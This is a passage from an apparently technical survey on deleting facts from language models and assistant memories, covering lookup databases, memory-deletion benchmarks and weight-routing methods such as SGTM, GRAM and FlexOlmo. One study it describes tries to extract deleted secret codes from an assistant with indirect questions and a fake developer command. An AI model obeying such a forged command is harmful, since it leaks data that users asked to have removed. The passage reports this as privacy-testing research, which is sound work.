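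The store also depends on the model that produced its keys. An operator can correct the text of an entry directly, but adding one requires running the model to compute a key. If the operator later fine-tunes the model, its hidden states change and the old keys may no longer match them. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Adding lookups to an existing model

LMLM and Co-LMLM have to be trained from scratch, so an operator can't apply them to an existing large model. Crespin and colleagues built KARLA by further training an existing Qwen3 model. Another language model writes the training paragraphs from facts in YAGO, with a lookup wherever a fact is needed, and training again leaves the looked-up values out of the loss. Each of YAGO's 99 usable relations gets its own token, so KARLA can't look up a relation that doesn't exist, but it needs more training whenever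 the operator adds a relation.

With the 4-billion-weight model and the database of exchanged facts, KARLA gave the changed answer 96.1% of the time overall, and 95.6% even for the most popular entities. The RAG system's figures were 87.3% and 77.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because KARLA was trained to use its lookups and the RAG system was only given instructions. Training a RAG model to follow its documents might close some of the gap. Fine-tuning the new facts into the weights took hundreds of training steps, whereas KARLA needed only the changed database.

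KARLA is much less suitable for deletion. Crespin and colleagues trained it to fall back on its weights when a lookup fails, by replacing the result with a failure signal in a tenth of the practice lookups. If an operator deletes an entry, KARLA is therefore likely to give whatever answer the original model learned. It marks which parts of a text came from the database, so a reader can at least tell that this answer didn't.

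Switching off the database shows roughly how much each system can still answer without it. In the table, "ordinary model" means a model trained without lookups or, for KARLA, the Qwen3 model before the extra training.

| System and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM (382 million weights), biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| LMLM (382 million), short statements from T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
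| Co-LMLM (360 million), SimpleQA Verified | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Co-LMLM (360 million), short statements from T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| KARLA (8 billion), PopQA | 27.3% | 80.6% | 27.2% |

Without its database, KARLA retains as much factual knowledge as the original model. Without theirs, LMLM and Co-LMLM score lower than ordinary models on T-REx, but they still complete many statements correctly. Some of these are easy to guess, such as the occupation of a man described as Indian, where the correct answer is "actor". T-REx also counts a completion as correct if the answer appears anywhere in its first five words.

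Guessing probably doesn't explain all of it, because the annotation misses some facts, which the model then learns in the ordinary way. Feldman and colleagues had an AI system check the annotation of 25 Wikipedia articles, and it found that 19 of 723 facts had no lookup. At that rate, a training text with 240 million marked facts would also contain several million unmarked ones. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some knowledge remains in LMLM's weights.

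### An audit of deleted facts

An average score can't show why a particular answer survived deletion. The answer may have come from the weights or from another entry in the database. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated the two by asking the same questions in three conditions:

- **Full:** the fact is in the database and lookups work.
- **Deleted, lookups on:** the fact is gone, but the model can still find other entries.
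- **Deleted, lookups off:** every lookup returns "unknown", so a correct answer has to come from the weights.

For a fact *f* with the right answer *o*, let *Y* be the model's answer. Two indicators record where a surviving answer came from:

L(f) = 1 if Y(lookups off) = o, and otherwise 0

R(f) = 1 if Y(lookups on) = o and Y(lookups off) ≠ o, and otherwise 0

The average of *L* is the rate of recall from the weights, and the average of *R* is the rate at which the database revealed the answer. For each deletion, Raeesi and Roed removed the triple and every version of it under another name, then checked that none was left. They tested the released LMLM with 382 million weights on 2,038 facts, with six forms of question for each, which made 12,228 deletions.

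The facts came from 13 databases. One used the data that Zhao and colleagues released. The other twelve were small collections about countries, politicians and sports, in four versions designed to make deletion easier or harder.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookups on | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from the original LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
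| Base | One entry for each fact | about 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Collision | Base, plus similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Alias | Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Noise | Base, plus other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

On the Noise databases, roughly two-fifths of the correct answers survived deletion. In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another entry still listed Washington as the seat of the government of the United States. The deletion procedure did not remove that entry because it has a different subject and relation, so the search found it and the model gave the deleted answer.

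The results behind these averages varied widely by subject. After deletion, the average score for overlap with the right answer fell only from 58% to 36% on the Noise database about countries, but from 44% to 5% on the one about sports. On the Noise database about politicians and two of the other sports databases, the system got almost nothing right even before deletion. A deletion test is not very informative when the system couldn't use the fact in the first place, so the combined figures probably understate how often a usable fact survives.

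Other features of the audit may exaggerate how often facts survive deletion. Raeesi and Roed set the search to return the closest entry even when its similarity was below 0.6, where the original LMLM would have received "unknown". An operator could prevent some of the leaks by refusing weak matches, but would also miss some legitimate ones. Some of the surviving answers may also be coincidences. If the entry for France's currency is gone and the search returns Germany's, the answer is still correct because both countries use the euro.

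Deletion can also produce new errors. When asked for the American capital, the system using a Collision database answered New York City, because the closest remaining entry gave the country's largest city. If an operator deletes a person's address, a search that always returns a result could supply someone else's.

Raeesi and Roed conclude that how completely a fact disappears depends mainly on the database administrator. They suggest storing alternative names as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion covers them all. They also suggest deleting every entry whose embedding is close enough to that of the deleted entry. This could remove too much, since the entry for Joseph Bonaparte's birth date may well lie close to Napoleon's. Unlearning involves a similar choice between leaving traces of a fact and damaging the knowledge around it, but a database administrator can read the list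 of entries before deleting them.

### What the audit shows about the weights

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in about 14 of 12,228 tests (0.11%). Partial matches were also rare. The few leaks seemed to concern well-known subjects, which presumably have the most unmarked mentions in the training text.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't state the deleted facts, but weaker evidence that its weights don't contain them. LMLM learned to repeat whatever a lookup returns, so it may well repeat "unknown" even when its weights favour the right answer. The T-REx score of 38.5% without the database suggests that a different test can draw out more knowledge, although that score includes lucky guesses. Raeesi and Roed used only prompts, and a relearning test could reveal knowledge that prompts miss.

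Still, the facts are more likely to be absent from LMLM's weights than from those of a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. LMLM's training, like the filtered training in *Deep Ignorance*, was meant to prevent the model from memorizing them, and the high loss on masked values suggests that this largely worked.

### Limits of size and subject

All the models trained from the start to keep facts out of their weights had fewer than 400 million weights, a small fraction of the size of a commercial assistant's model. Larger models usually memorize more from the same text, so the facts that annotation misses could matter more for them. Raeesi and Roed also leave open how deletion would work on all 54.6 million triples. A store of that size could contain many more entries from which a deleted fact could be inferred, and its administrator couldn't read the whole store to find them.

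The tests mostly cover short English statements about named people, places and things. The audit also didn't test whether the system could work out a deleted fact by combining remaining entries.

Much of what a model knows doesn't fit into database entries. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights, and they found no good format for knowledge more complex than triples. Co-LMLM can store longer pieces of text, but each one still answers a single question. A database can hold a software vulnerability's name and discovery date. But the ability to find and exploit new vulnerabilities develops from many examples and stays in the weights, so an operator can't remove it by deleting a row.

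## Experiments on deleting from an assistant's stored memories

An LMLM's database holds facts that software has already sorted into entries. An assistant's long-term memory is less orderly because it comes from conversations. Users mention things in passing, the software copies them into several kinds of record, and months later a user may ask the assistant to forget one of them.

### How one statement becomes several records

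Suppose a user writes, "I've moved to 14 Mill Lane, so please find me a dentist nearby." Depending on its design, the software may then keep the address in up to six forms:

1. the message itself, word for word (researchers call each message or reply a turn)
2. an embedding of the message, for later searches
3. an extracted fact, such as "home address: 14 Mill Lane"
4. a summary of the session, such as "the user has moved and wants a dentist near Mill Lane"
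5. a plan, such as a search for dentists within two kilometres of the address
6. the key-value cache that the model computes from any of these texts while the session is open

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory designs. Turn RAG and Session RAG both keep every turn and search by embedding, but Turn RAG returns single turns and Session RAG returns whole sessions. MemoryBank adds daily summaries to the raw turns. Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as short narratives, and LightMem keeps merged summaries without the raw text.

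The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "split forgetting" for cases where the operator deletes only one of these copies and the others remain, such as when an old address survives in a cached response after its record is gone. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MemLeak*, measure how complete a deletion is by the fraction of copies deleted. Deleting only the extracted fact about Mill Lane gives 1/6, or 17%. Even 5/6 may not help the user much, since one readable copy is enough to reveal the address.

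### Raw records, summaries and embeddings

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how extensive a deletion has to be to work. They hid random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in chat histories, which the software stored as raw turns, key personal facts or one-sentence summaries. They then deleted the codes in different ways and tried to make the assistant reveal them with direct questions, indirect questions and a fake developer command.

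When the software stored only raw turns, deleting the code from them cut recovery from 79% to zero. When it also kept summaries of key facts, deleting the code from the raw turns left recovery unchanged at 21%. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, removing the code from every layer, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction mark each brought recovery to zero. These figures come from only 50 conversations with one model, though a second model gave similar results.

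The 21% rate is low because the summaries usually left out the code. A home address is more useful to an assistant than a random code, so summaries would probably include an address more often. The test also counted only exact copies of the code, whereas a summary can describe an address or an illness in other words.

The experiment provides less evidence about embeddings. When Chen and colleagues deleted a code only from the raw text, they left the old embedding in place, but they checked only the assistant's replies for the code. They leave for future work the question of what could still be recovered from an embedding or a cache.

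Deleting a whole summary can also remove too much. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) points out that a summary may combine several sources, so the software must identify which parts depend on the deleted source. The paper also describes a risk of "backflow" from the model's weights, which may still hold the information after it is deleted from memory.

### Sessions that are still open

Deleting a saved memory may have no effect on a conversation already in progress. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, ran 280 sessions in which an assistant received a private detail and used it in its work, sometimes in a summary or a plan. After they deleted the saved memory, the detail came back exactly as often as it did without deletion, in 86% to 100% of cases depending on the type of task.

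Telling the assistant to forget the detail suppressed it without removing it. This seemed to work better at first, because the detail never appeared in the answer on one type of task. But when Yao and colleagues asked six different questions, at least one drew it out every time. Asking the assistant what it had been told to forget revealed the detail in 87% to 100% of cases.

The assistant's behavior can also depend on information it never mentions. In another test, a user withdrew a preference against one of two similar providers. An assistant that had never been given the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. The assistant avoided it every time after the saved memory was deleted, and 80% of the time after the original text was deleted but the summaries remained. It never stated the withdrawn preference, so searching its responses for forbidden words would have found nothing.

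Yao and colleagues propose going back to the point just before the detail arrived and rerunning the session without it. They describe the session as

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where *Rₜ* is everything the session holds after step *t*, including the cache, and *oₜ* is the new input at that step. *F* stands for the model and the software around it. If the detail first arrives at step τ of *T*, all the earlier steps are the same as they would have been without it. The software therefore has to rerun only *T* − τ + 1 steps. If a user reveals an address at step 31 of 40, that is 10 steps instead of 40. Sharded training with saved slices uses the same idea for weights.

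None of the tests recovered the detail from the rerun sessions, which behaved like sessions restarted from the beginning. The software had to recompute an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Most of this saving came from reusing the cache for the unaffected beginning, which alone reduced the number to 202. Removing only the detail's own tokens from the cache didn't work, because the model had already used them to compute what came after. On one type of task, the detail still came back in 93% of cases.

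The method can't take back an email that the assistant has already sent. It also replays the user's later messages unchanged, although the user might have written something else if the assistant had never known the detail.

### Asking the assistant to forget

Users will often ask for a deletion in the chat instead of looking for a delete button. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested such requests in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), using a benchmark called Bemula. It contains 50 invented dialogues of up to 3,500 turns and 135 requests to forget. Some requests concern a single fact or a combination of facts, and others concern everything medical, everything from a certain period, or a conclusion that the user never stated. Some ask to replace an old fact with a new one.

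Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. Xie and colleagues credit a system with forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version, because a system that never stored the fact would otherwise appear to have forgotten it. They also test whether the system still recalls unrelated facts, can store similar new ones and resists five kinds of trick question.

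The tests covered six memory systems, with up to three language models each, as well as models that had the whole conversation in their input. No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

However, the test is very strict. A request about a single fact passes only if the system gets all of its roughly 11 questions right, including those on unrelated facts. If errors were independent, a system that was right 90% of the time would pass only about 31% of these requests (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). A trick question also seems to earn credit only if it works in the control version, so one that never works would count against every system.

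The scores for plain questions about the facts the systems were asked to forget are more informative. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the memory system Mem0 correctly reported the fact as unavailable only 8.5% of the time, and LangMem 37.9%. LangMem scored only 20% on questions about unrelated facts, partly because it had deleted information nobody had asked it to delete, such as a street address. But it also remembered only half of the tested facts in the control version, so excessive deletion doesn't fully explain the low score.

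Most deletion requests failed because they never led to a deletion. The simplest retrieval system had no way to delete anything, so it stored the request as one more message. LightMem could change its memory only in a separate process outside the dialogue, and SimpleMem never edited its notes after writing them. Requests to replace a fact succeeded more often. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value often remained in the store, and trick questions could make the system return it.

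A direct deletion command works much better than a request in the chat. When Wang and Zhang had software delete facts from Mem0 and then asked about them directly, the facts came back less than 1% of the time. The two tests used different questions and models, but much of the gap probably comes from whether the deletion function ran at all. An operator could fix many of the failures in Bemula by connecting chat requests to that function.

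A deletion function has to select the right records. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested 13 memory configurations on 385 difficult cases. In some, the store held the same email address with different spacing or capitals. In others, the user wanted to delete one address but keep another that began the same way. Three stores that matched text by fixed rules or embeddings passed 63% to 68% of the cases. Two stores passed 92% to 93% when a language model interpreted each deletion request before the store carried it out. This took about 2.3 seconds per case and cost about 17 cents in total for all 385 cases.

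The gain was smaller on 77 cases that outside contributors wrote, at 12 and 18 percentage points for the two stores. Yang also supplied one of the stores. The test counted a deletion as successful if certain words no longer appeared in the search results, which checks that the right record is gone but not whether anyone can work out the deleted fact from the remaining records.

### Secrets that other records imply

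Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark, MemCut, to test this kind of inference. It contains 456 invented secrets in 15 conversations, which each cover one to three months and have an average of 2,893 turns. For every secret, they marked the turns that state it (the disclosure) and the turns that together imply it (the evidence). They also listed every sufficient set, meaning a minimal group of evidence turns that is enough to work out the secret.

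In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that the user's company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages still show that the company hired the firm, that a certain woman owns it, that she is married to a certain man, and that he is the finance chief. None of these facts reveals the secret alone, but a reader who has all four can work it out.

A deletion *X* is complete if

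D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

where *D* is the disclosure and 𝒮 is the collection of all sufficient sets. In words, the operator has to delete every turn that states the secret and at least one turn from every group that implies it.

In the example, two turns support each of the four links, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sufficient sets. Deleting both turns about the marriage breaks all 16. Deleting one turn from each link removes twice as many turns but leaves one set intact, so the secret can still be inferred. Across all the secrets, the smallest complete deletion takes three evidence turns on average and never more than five.

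Zhang and colleagues tried three deletion procedures:

- **Disclosure only:** the software deletes the turns that state the secret and everything derived from them.
- **Ranked cleanup:** it also searches the memory with the user's request and deletes the ten turns that match best.
- **Guided cleanup:** a language model instead chooses ten turns to delete from the best twenty matches.

They then asked the model a multiple-choice question about each secret, with an option to decline. To measure residual recovery, they gave the model every remaining record derived from the disclosure or the evidence. The table shows the range across four language models.

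| Memory design | Disclosure only | Ranked cleanup | Guided cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG | 96–99% | 59–62% | 41–46% |
| Session RAG | 97–99% | 71–74% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank | 93–99% | 81–86% | 72–76% |
| Nemori | 85–94% | 65–69% | 52–57% |
| LightMem | 89–94% | 48–58% | 39–43% |

Whenever the software deleted a turn, it also deleted every summary or extracted fact derived from it, so leftover copies don't explain these results. Even with Turn RAG, which doesn't create any summaries, the model could still work out more than two-fifths of the secrets after the guided cleanup.

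Guessing doesn't explain these results either, because the model had to choose the right answer twice, with the options in a different order each time. In a separate check, a model answered 96% to 99% of the questions from the combined evidence, but none from the best single turn, from the question alone, or from the rest of the conversation without the evidence and the disclosure.

### Why a failure to answer doesn't prove forgetting

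Zhang and colleagues also measured native recovery, which is how often the model answers correctly when it uses the assistant's own search. The difference between the two measures shows how much the search misses. They define the hidden-risk share as

hidden-risk share = (residual recovery − native recovery) / residual recovery

For Turn RAG with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model could still work out 47 of the 456 secrets through the assistant's search after the guided cleanup (native recovery of 10.3%), and 202 from what remained (residual recovery of 44.3%). The hidden-risk share is therefore (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3 = 76.7%. An operator who tested only the assistant would have missed at least 155 recoverable secrets.

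For this system, the hidden-risk share was 5% before any deletion, 39% after removing the disclosure and 62% after the ranked cleanup. The share was higher after the guided cleanup than before any deletion in all 20 combinations of memory design and model. The cleanup removes the records that are easiest to find and leaves those the search tends to miss. A different question or a better search engine installed later could still retrieve them. Unlearned weights pose the same problem when a model fails to answer a test question but answers a rephrased version.

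Residual recovery may overstate the immediate danger, because the model receives exactly the records it needs. A real snoop would have to find at least one sufficient set of two to five turns among thousands of others. But the average conversation is only 116,000 tokens long, so many current models can read all of it at once.

### Why the cleanup missed the evidence

The cleanup searches for records that resemble the user's request, but evidence is often worded differently. A request about a conflict of interest may share few words with a message about dinner with the finance chief and his wife. In that example, the turns containing evidence ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. Two of them, from different links, were among the top twenty matches, and the secret was still recoverable after both were deleted.

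Zhang and colleagues varied the search on 144 of the secrets. With Turn RAG, the top twenty matches contained an average of 4.5 of the roughly 8 evidence turns, and deleting all twenty left 47% to 51% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting ten turns chosen from the top sixty left 31% to 40% recoverable, so widening the search helped more than deleting more turns.

Across 132 combinations of settings, residual recovery was close to a straight line:

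residual recovery ≈ 13 × (8.2 − k) percent

where *k* is the average number of evidence turns deleted. With 4.4 turns deleted, the formula gives 49%, close to the measured 50%. The line reaches zero only when almost all the evidence is gone, although three well-chosen deletions would have been enough for an average secret.

Secrets based on chains of relationships were the hardest to remove. About 72% of them survived the guided cleanup in the designs other than Session RAG, even though they needed the fewest deletions, 2.7 on average. Only 24% of the secrets based on adding up several values survived, since removing one value can make the total wrong and the relevant turns are easier to find. Zhang and colleagues suggest following the names in a request from one record to the next, which could reach every evidence turn in the finance chief example. They didn't test this method, so their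 results show how well existing search tools support deletion, not the best an operator could achieve.

### Inference without a planned trail

MemCut gives every secret a trail of evidence, so it can't show how often such trails occur in real memories. Wang and Zhang provide some evidence from profiles of invented users, which weren't designed to include a trail for each fact. After they deleted a fact, a model could work it out from the user's remaining text records in 18.3% of 300 cases. These profiles are also artificial, and the facts a language model invents for one person may fit together more neatly than facts about a real person.

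Pictures can also reveal a deleted fact. In one case, the system deleted a user's preference for diving in warm tropical waters, along with the pictures attached to it. The remaining pictures included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast, and a model worked out the preference from them. The model recovered 12% of the deleted facts from the user's remaining pictures, compared with 0.3% when it had another user's pictures and none when it had no pictures. Nearly half of the facts recovered from pictures could not be recovered from the remaining text, so an operator who checked only text would have missed them.

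The model recovered 48.7% of deleted facts when the system left those facts' own pictures in place. According to Wang and Zhang, software can prevent this by recording which pictures belong to which fact and deleting each fact together with its pictures. This does not solve the remaining 12%, where the pictures belong to facts that the user wanted to keep.

Engineers can therefore fix missed copies, requests that never reach the store and deletions that remove the wrong record. Tracking the source of each record won't prevent someone from inferring a deleted fact from records that don't state it, because those records aren't copies of it. Moving the memory into the weights wouldn't prevent this either, since a model can also infer a forgotten fact from related ones. But in a readable store, the operator can at least look for the records that imply the fact.

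An assistant with tools may also find a deleted fact outside its memory. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that the assistant could search the web, query another database or follow a link saved during earlier work.

### What preventing inference costs

In principle, deleting about 3% of a conversation would break the trails in MemCut. Each conversation contains about 30 secrets with three evidence turns each, or about 90 turns in total. The guided cleanup deletes up to ten turns per secret, which could add up to about a tenth of the conversation and would still leave many secrets recoverable.

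Many of these deletions also remove irrelevant turns. With Turn RAG and DeepSeek, more than half of the ten turns chosen from the best twenty were unrelated to the secret. Deleting all twenty removed about ten more irrelevant turns per secret, but reduced residual recovery by only 1.4 percentage points. Choosing ten from the best sixty removed fewer irrelevant turns and reduced residual recovery by 12.5 points, so a better search can improve both privacy and the accuracy of the deletions.

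Even an accurate deletion can make the assistant less useful. The user may need the memory of the contract with the firm for an audit, or the memory of the dinner to plan the next one. Zhang and colleagues counted irrelevant deletions but didn't measure how well the assistant did other tasks afterwards.

Wang and Zhang had a model flag every remaining picture related to the deleted fact. Removing the flagged pictures lowered recovery of the fact from 12% to 2%, but it also deleted 21% of the pictures the user had meant to keep, or about 11 for each leak prevented. A user might accept that loss to hide an affair, but probably not to tidy up old preferences.

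Database researchers face the same choice. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's salary band. If the operator deletes it, anyone can still guess it, because three other employees at the same level are all in band B4. Deleting the level as well would still leave the team, job title and manager, which also help to identify the band.

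One proposal is that deletion should undo only what storing the fact added. If colleagues' records already made an observer 80% sure of the band, the operator would have to return the observer to 80% certainty, not to complete ignorance. An operator could also accept a small, stated increase above that level in order to keep more of the other data. Either guarantee depends on knowing which facts imply which others, and new records can create new connections after the deletion.

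The extra deletions can themselves reveal information. Suppose team and job title predict salary only in band B3 and above. If the operator deletes both to protect one employee's salary, an observer who notices the gaps can infer that the salary is probably in B3 or above. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, most existing systems control only what remains in the database, not what the pattern of deletions reveals.

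## Experiments with separable parts of the weights and with memory written as code

Some designs fall between ordinary weights and an external store. Training can direct what a model learns about one subject into a known group of weights, which the operator can later switch off. An AI agent can also save what it learns as code, which people can read and change.

### Gradient routing

At each training step, the software computes a gradient for every weight, a number that describes how a small change to that weight would affect the loss. Ordinary training uses these gradients to adjust all the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of the adjustments depending on the text. In simplified form, each weight *w* changes according to

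w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the gradient, η sets the size of the step, and *m* is 1 if the current text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. An operator could let texts about Napoleon change only a few hundred weights, then set those weights to zero after training.

Cloud and colleagues tried to remove what a model with 28 million weights learned from children's stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the collection. They added extra neurons to the model and directed learning from those stories into them. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. Then they retrained it on 64 forest stories. After they corrected for its weaker general performance, it resisted relearning about as well as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. A model trained without any forest stories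 resisted better.

The ranking changed when some of the forest stories had no label. Filtering left the unlabeled stories in the training data, so the whole model learned from them. Gradient routing removed more of the model's ability with forest stories than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labeled stories, they also help to predict the unlabeled ones. The rest of the network then makes fewer errors on those stories, so training teaches it less about forests. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number. Absorption can therefore capture material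 that nobody labeled, but it also makes it hard to remove California without affecting Oregon.

A larger test routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights. At first, deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than those of virology text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.03 higher on web text. The lasting effect was specific to virology but modest, since a loss increase of 0.18 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average.

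### Selective gradient masking

Missing labels are a practical problem because classifiers that sort training text make many mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which can catch 98% of hazardous biology documents only if more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), sorts training text into three groups:

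- Text that clearly belongs to the subject changes only the designated weights.
- Text that clearly doesn't belong to it passes through the network with the designated weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Uncertain text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

SGTM directly blocks changes to the weights. The original method blocked signals travelling back through the network, which also altered the changes to other weights and let some information about the subject reach weights outside the designated group.

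To measure how much knowledge ends up outside the designated weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text unlabeled. With the designated weights removed, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The leakage was greater in smaller models.

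They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. The designated group contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering). The relearning test measured how much training on biology each model needed to match an ordinary model.

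| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

This is much stronger evidence of removal than a failed answer to a test question. But part of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an undertrained filtered model of equal general quality, the later part of its relearning looked like that of the weakly filtered model. SGTM also needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Both models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so these results concern only how well they predicted text.

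### Modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, places a small module for each subject beside the main feed-forward part of every layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h)

where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the main part, *Eᵢ* is the module for subject *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so one model can serve a virologist with the virology module and everyone else without it.

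The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module switched off, the model predicted text on that subject about as poorly as a model trained on data with that subject filtered out. This held for models of up to 5 billion weights. Training five filtered models for five groups of users would take five times as much computation as training one.

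Retraining on 512 passages from the removed subject restored about as much ability as it did in a filtered model, whereas it mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. This was a mild test, though, because it used only about half a million tokens. A model trained with SGTM needed 92 million to catch up with an ordinary model.

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When half the training data had no labels, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. General knowledge of language helps with any subject, so a ratio of zero isn't a realistic target. In a separate test on children's stories, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 for a category it had never seen.

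A model with a GRAM module switched off has still learned from the subject's texts. In the 800-million-weight experiment, each batch of those texts had a 50% chance of also changing the main part of the network. Roland and colleagues allow this because it improves performance when the module is on, but it makes the switched-off model's similarity to a filtered model an experimental result, not a guarantee. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

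The operator has to choose the subjects before training and can only remove whole subjects. GRAM kept 20 categories of children's stories apart, but separating the birthdays of individual generals would require a much finer division. Roland and colleagues mention a concurrent 2026 method by Ghosal and others that assigns individual facts to removable weights and was tested at a single model size.

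### MemSinks

An earlier paper, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), studied passages that a model memorizes because they recur in its training text. Neurons that store such a passage often also help with language in general. Methods that search a trained model for these neurons were therefore worse at removing ordinary stories than random strings of tokens.

Ghosal and colleagues first tried plain gradient masking, which let repeated passages change only a designated set of neurons. The model learned less overall because its other neurons could not learn from the repeated text. Deleting the designated neurons also did more harm the longer training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. SGTM and GRAM reduce this second problem by sometimes training the main part of the network without the removable weights.

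MemSinks, the method they developed instead, lets every passage change the shared neurons. In their first experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were shared and the rest were "sinks". Each passage has an identification number that switches on the same 30% of the sinks every time the passage appears. Other passages partly overwrite what the shared neurons have memorized, but they disturb a given passage's sinks less often. A passage's exact wording therefore builds up in its sinks, while general patterns, which many passages reinforce, build up in the shared neurons.

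When 100 stories each appeared 128 times in training, an ordinary model's loss on them fell almost to zero. A model trained with MemSinks, after its sinks were removed, had about two-thirds the loss of a model that hadn't memorized the stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorized and new stories, without making the models worse at new ones. Removing the sinks therefore eliminated much of the memorization, but not all of it. Ghosal and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work, so these results can't show how quickly retraining would bring the stories back.

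MemSinks doesn't offer clean removal of a single passage, despite the separate identification numbers. The tests removed all the sinks together, and there are far fewer sinks than passages. If the 30% selections are independent, about 30 of the 100 repeated stories use any given sink, so deleting one story's sinks would damage the model's memory of all the others. The method also requires repeated copies to be identified. It tolerated errors in 10% of the identification numbers but worked much less well when half were wrong.

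### Modules that data owners can withdraw

A newspaper may allow a developer to train on its archive for a limited time and then want to withdraw it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model for this purpose. It is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain several alternative feed-forward parts (the experts) and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Building it takes three steps:

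1. The developer trains a model on public text.
2. Each data owner copies that model's feed-forward parts and trains the copy on its own data, while the rest of the model stays frozen.
3. The developer adds the trained copies to the public model as experts. Each owner also supplies a list of numbers that the router compares with a token's hidden state to decide whether to use that owner's expert.

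To withdraw the newspaper's data, the operator deletes its expert and its list. Nobody has to retrain anything, because no other expert has learned from the archive. Sharded training uses the same principle but spreads one owner's records over many shards, whereas FlexOlmo keeps them together. The guarantee holds only if the data sets don't overlap, because if another owner's data includes the same articles, that owner's expert will still contain them.

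As an optional last step, the developer can tune the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. A classifier trained on the private data selects those documents, so the tuning could also leave a faint trace of an owner's data in the lists that remain after that owner leaves. Skipping the tuning lowered the average score over 31 tasks only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

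The full model had 37 billion weights and experts for seven kinds of data, including news, code and mathematics. Without the news expert, it did worse at writing news but about as well as before on unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues also tested whether models would reproduce private text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and had it continue each one ten times. A model trained only on the mathematics data closely reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert 0.7%, and the public model, which had never seen them, 0.1%. They didn't report a rate for FlexOlmo with that expert removed, but the design implies that it should be close to the public model's.

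Withdrawing an expert removes everything its owner contributed. To remove one article, the newspaper would have to retrain its expert without it, and each expert in this experiment was trained on 50 billion tokens.

### Adapters for individual users

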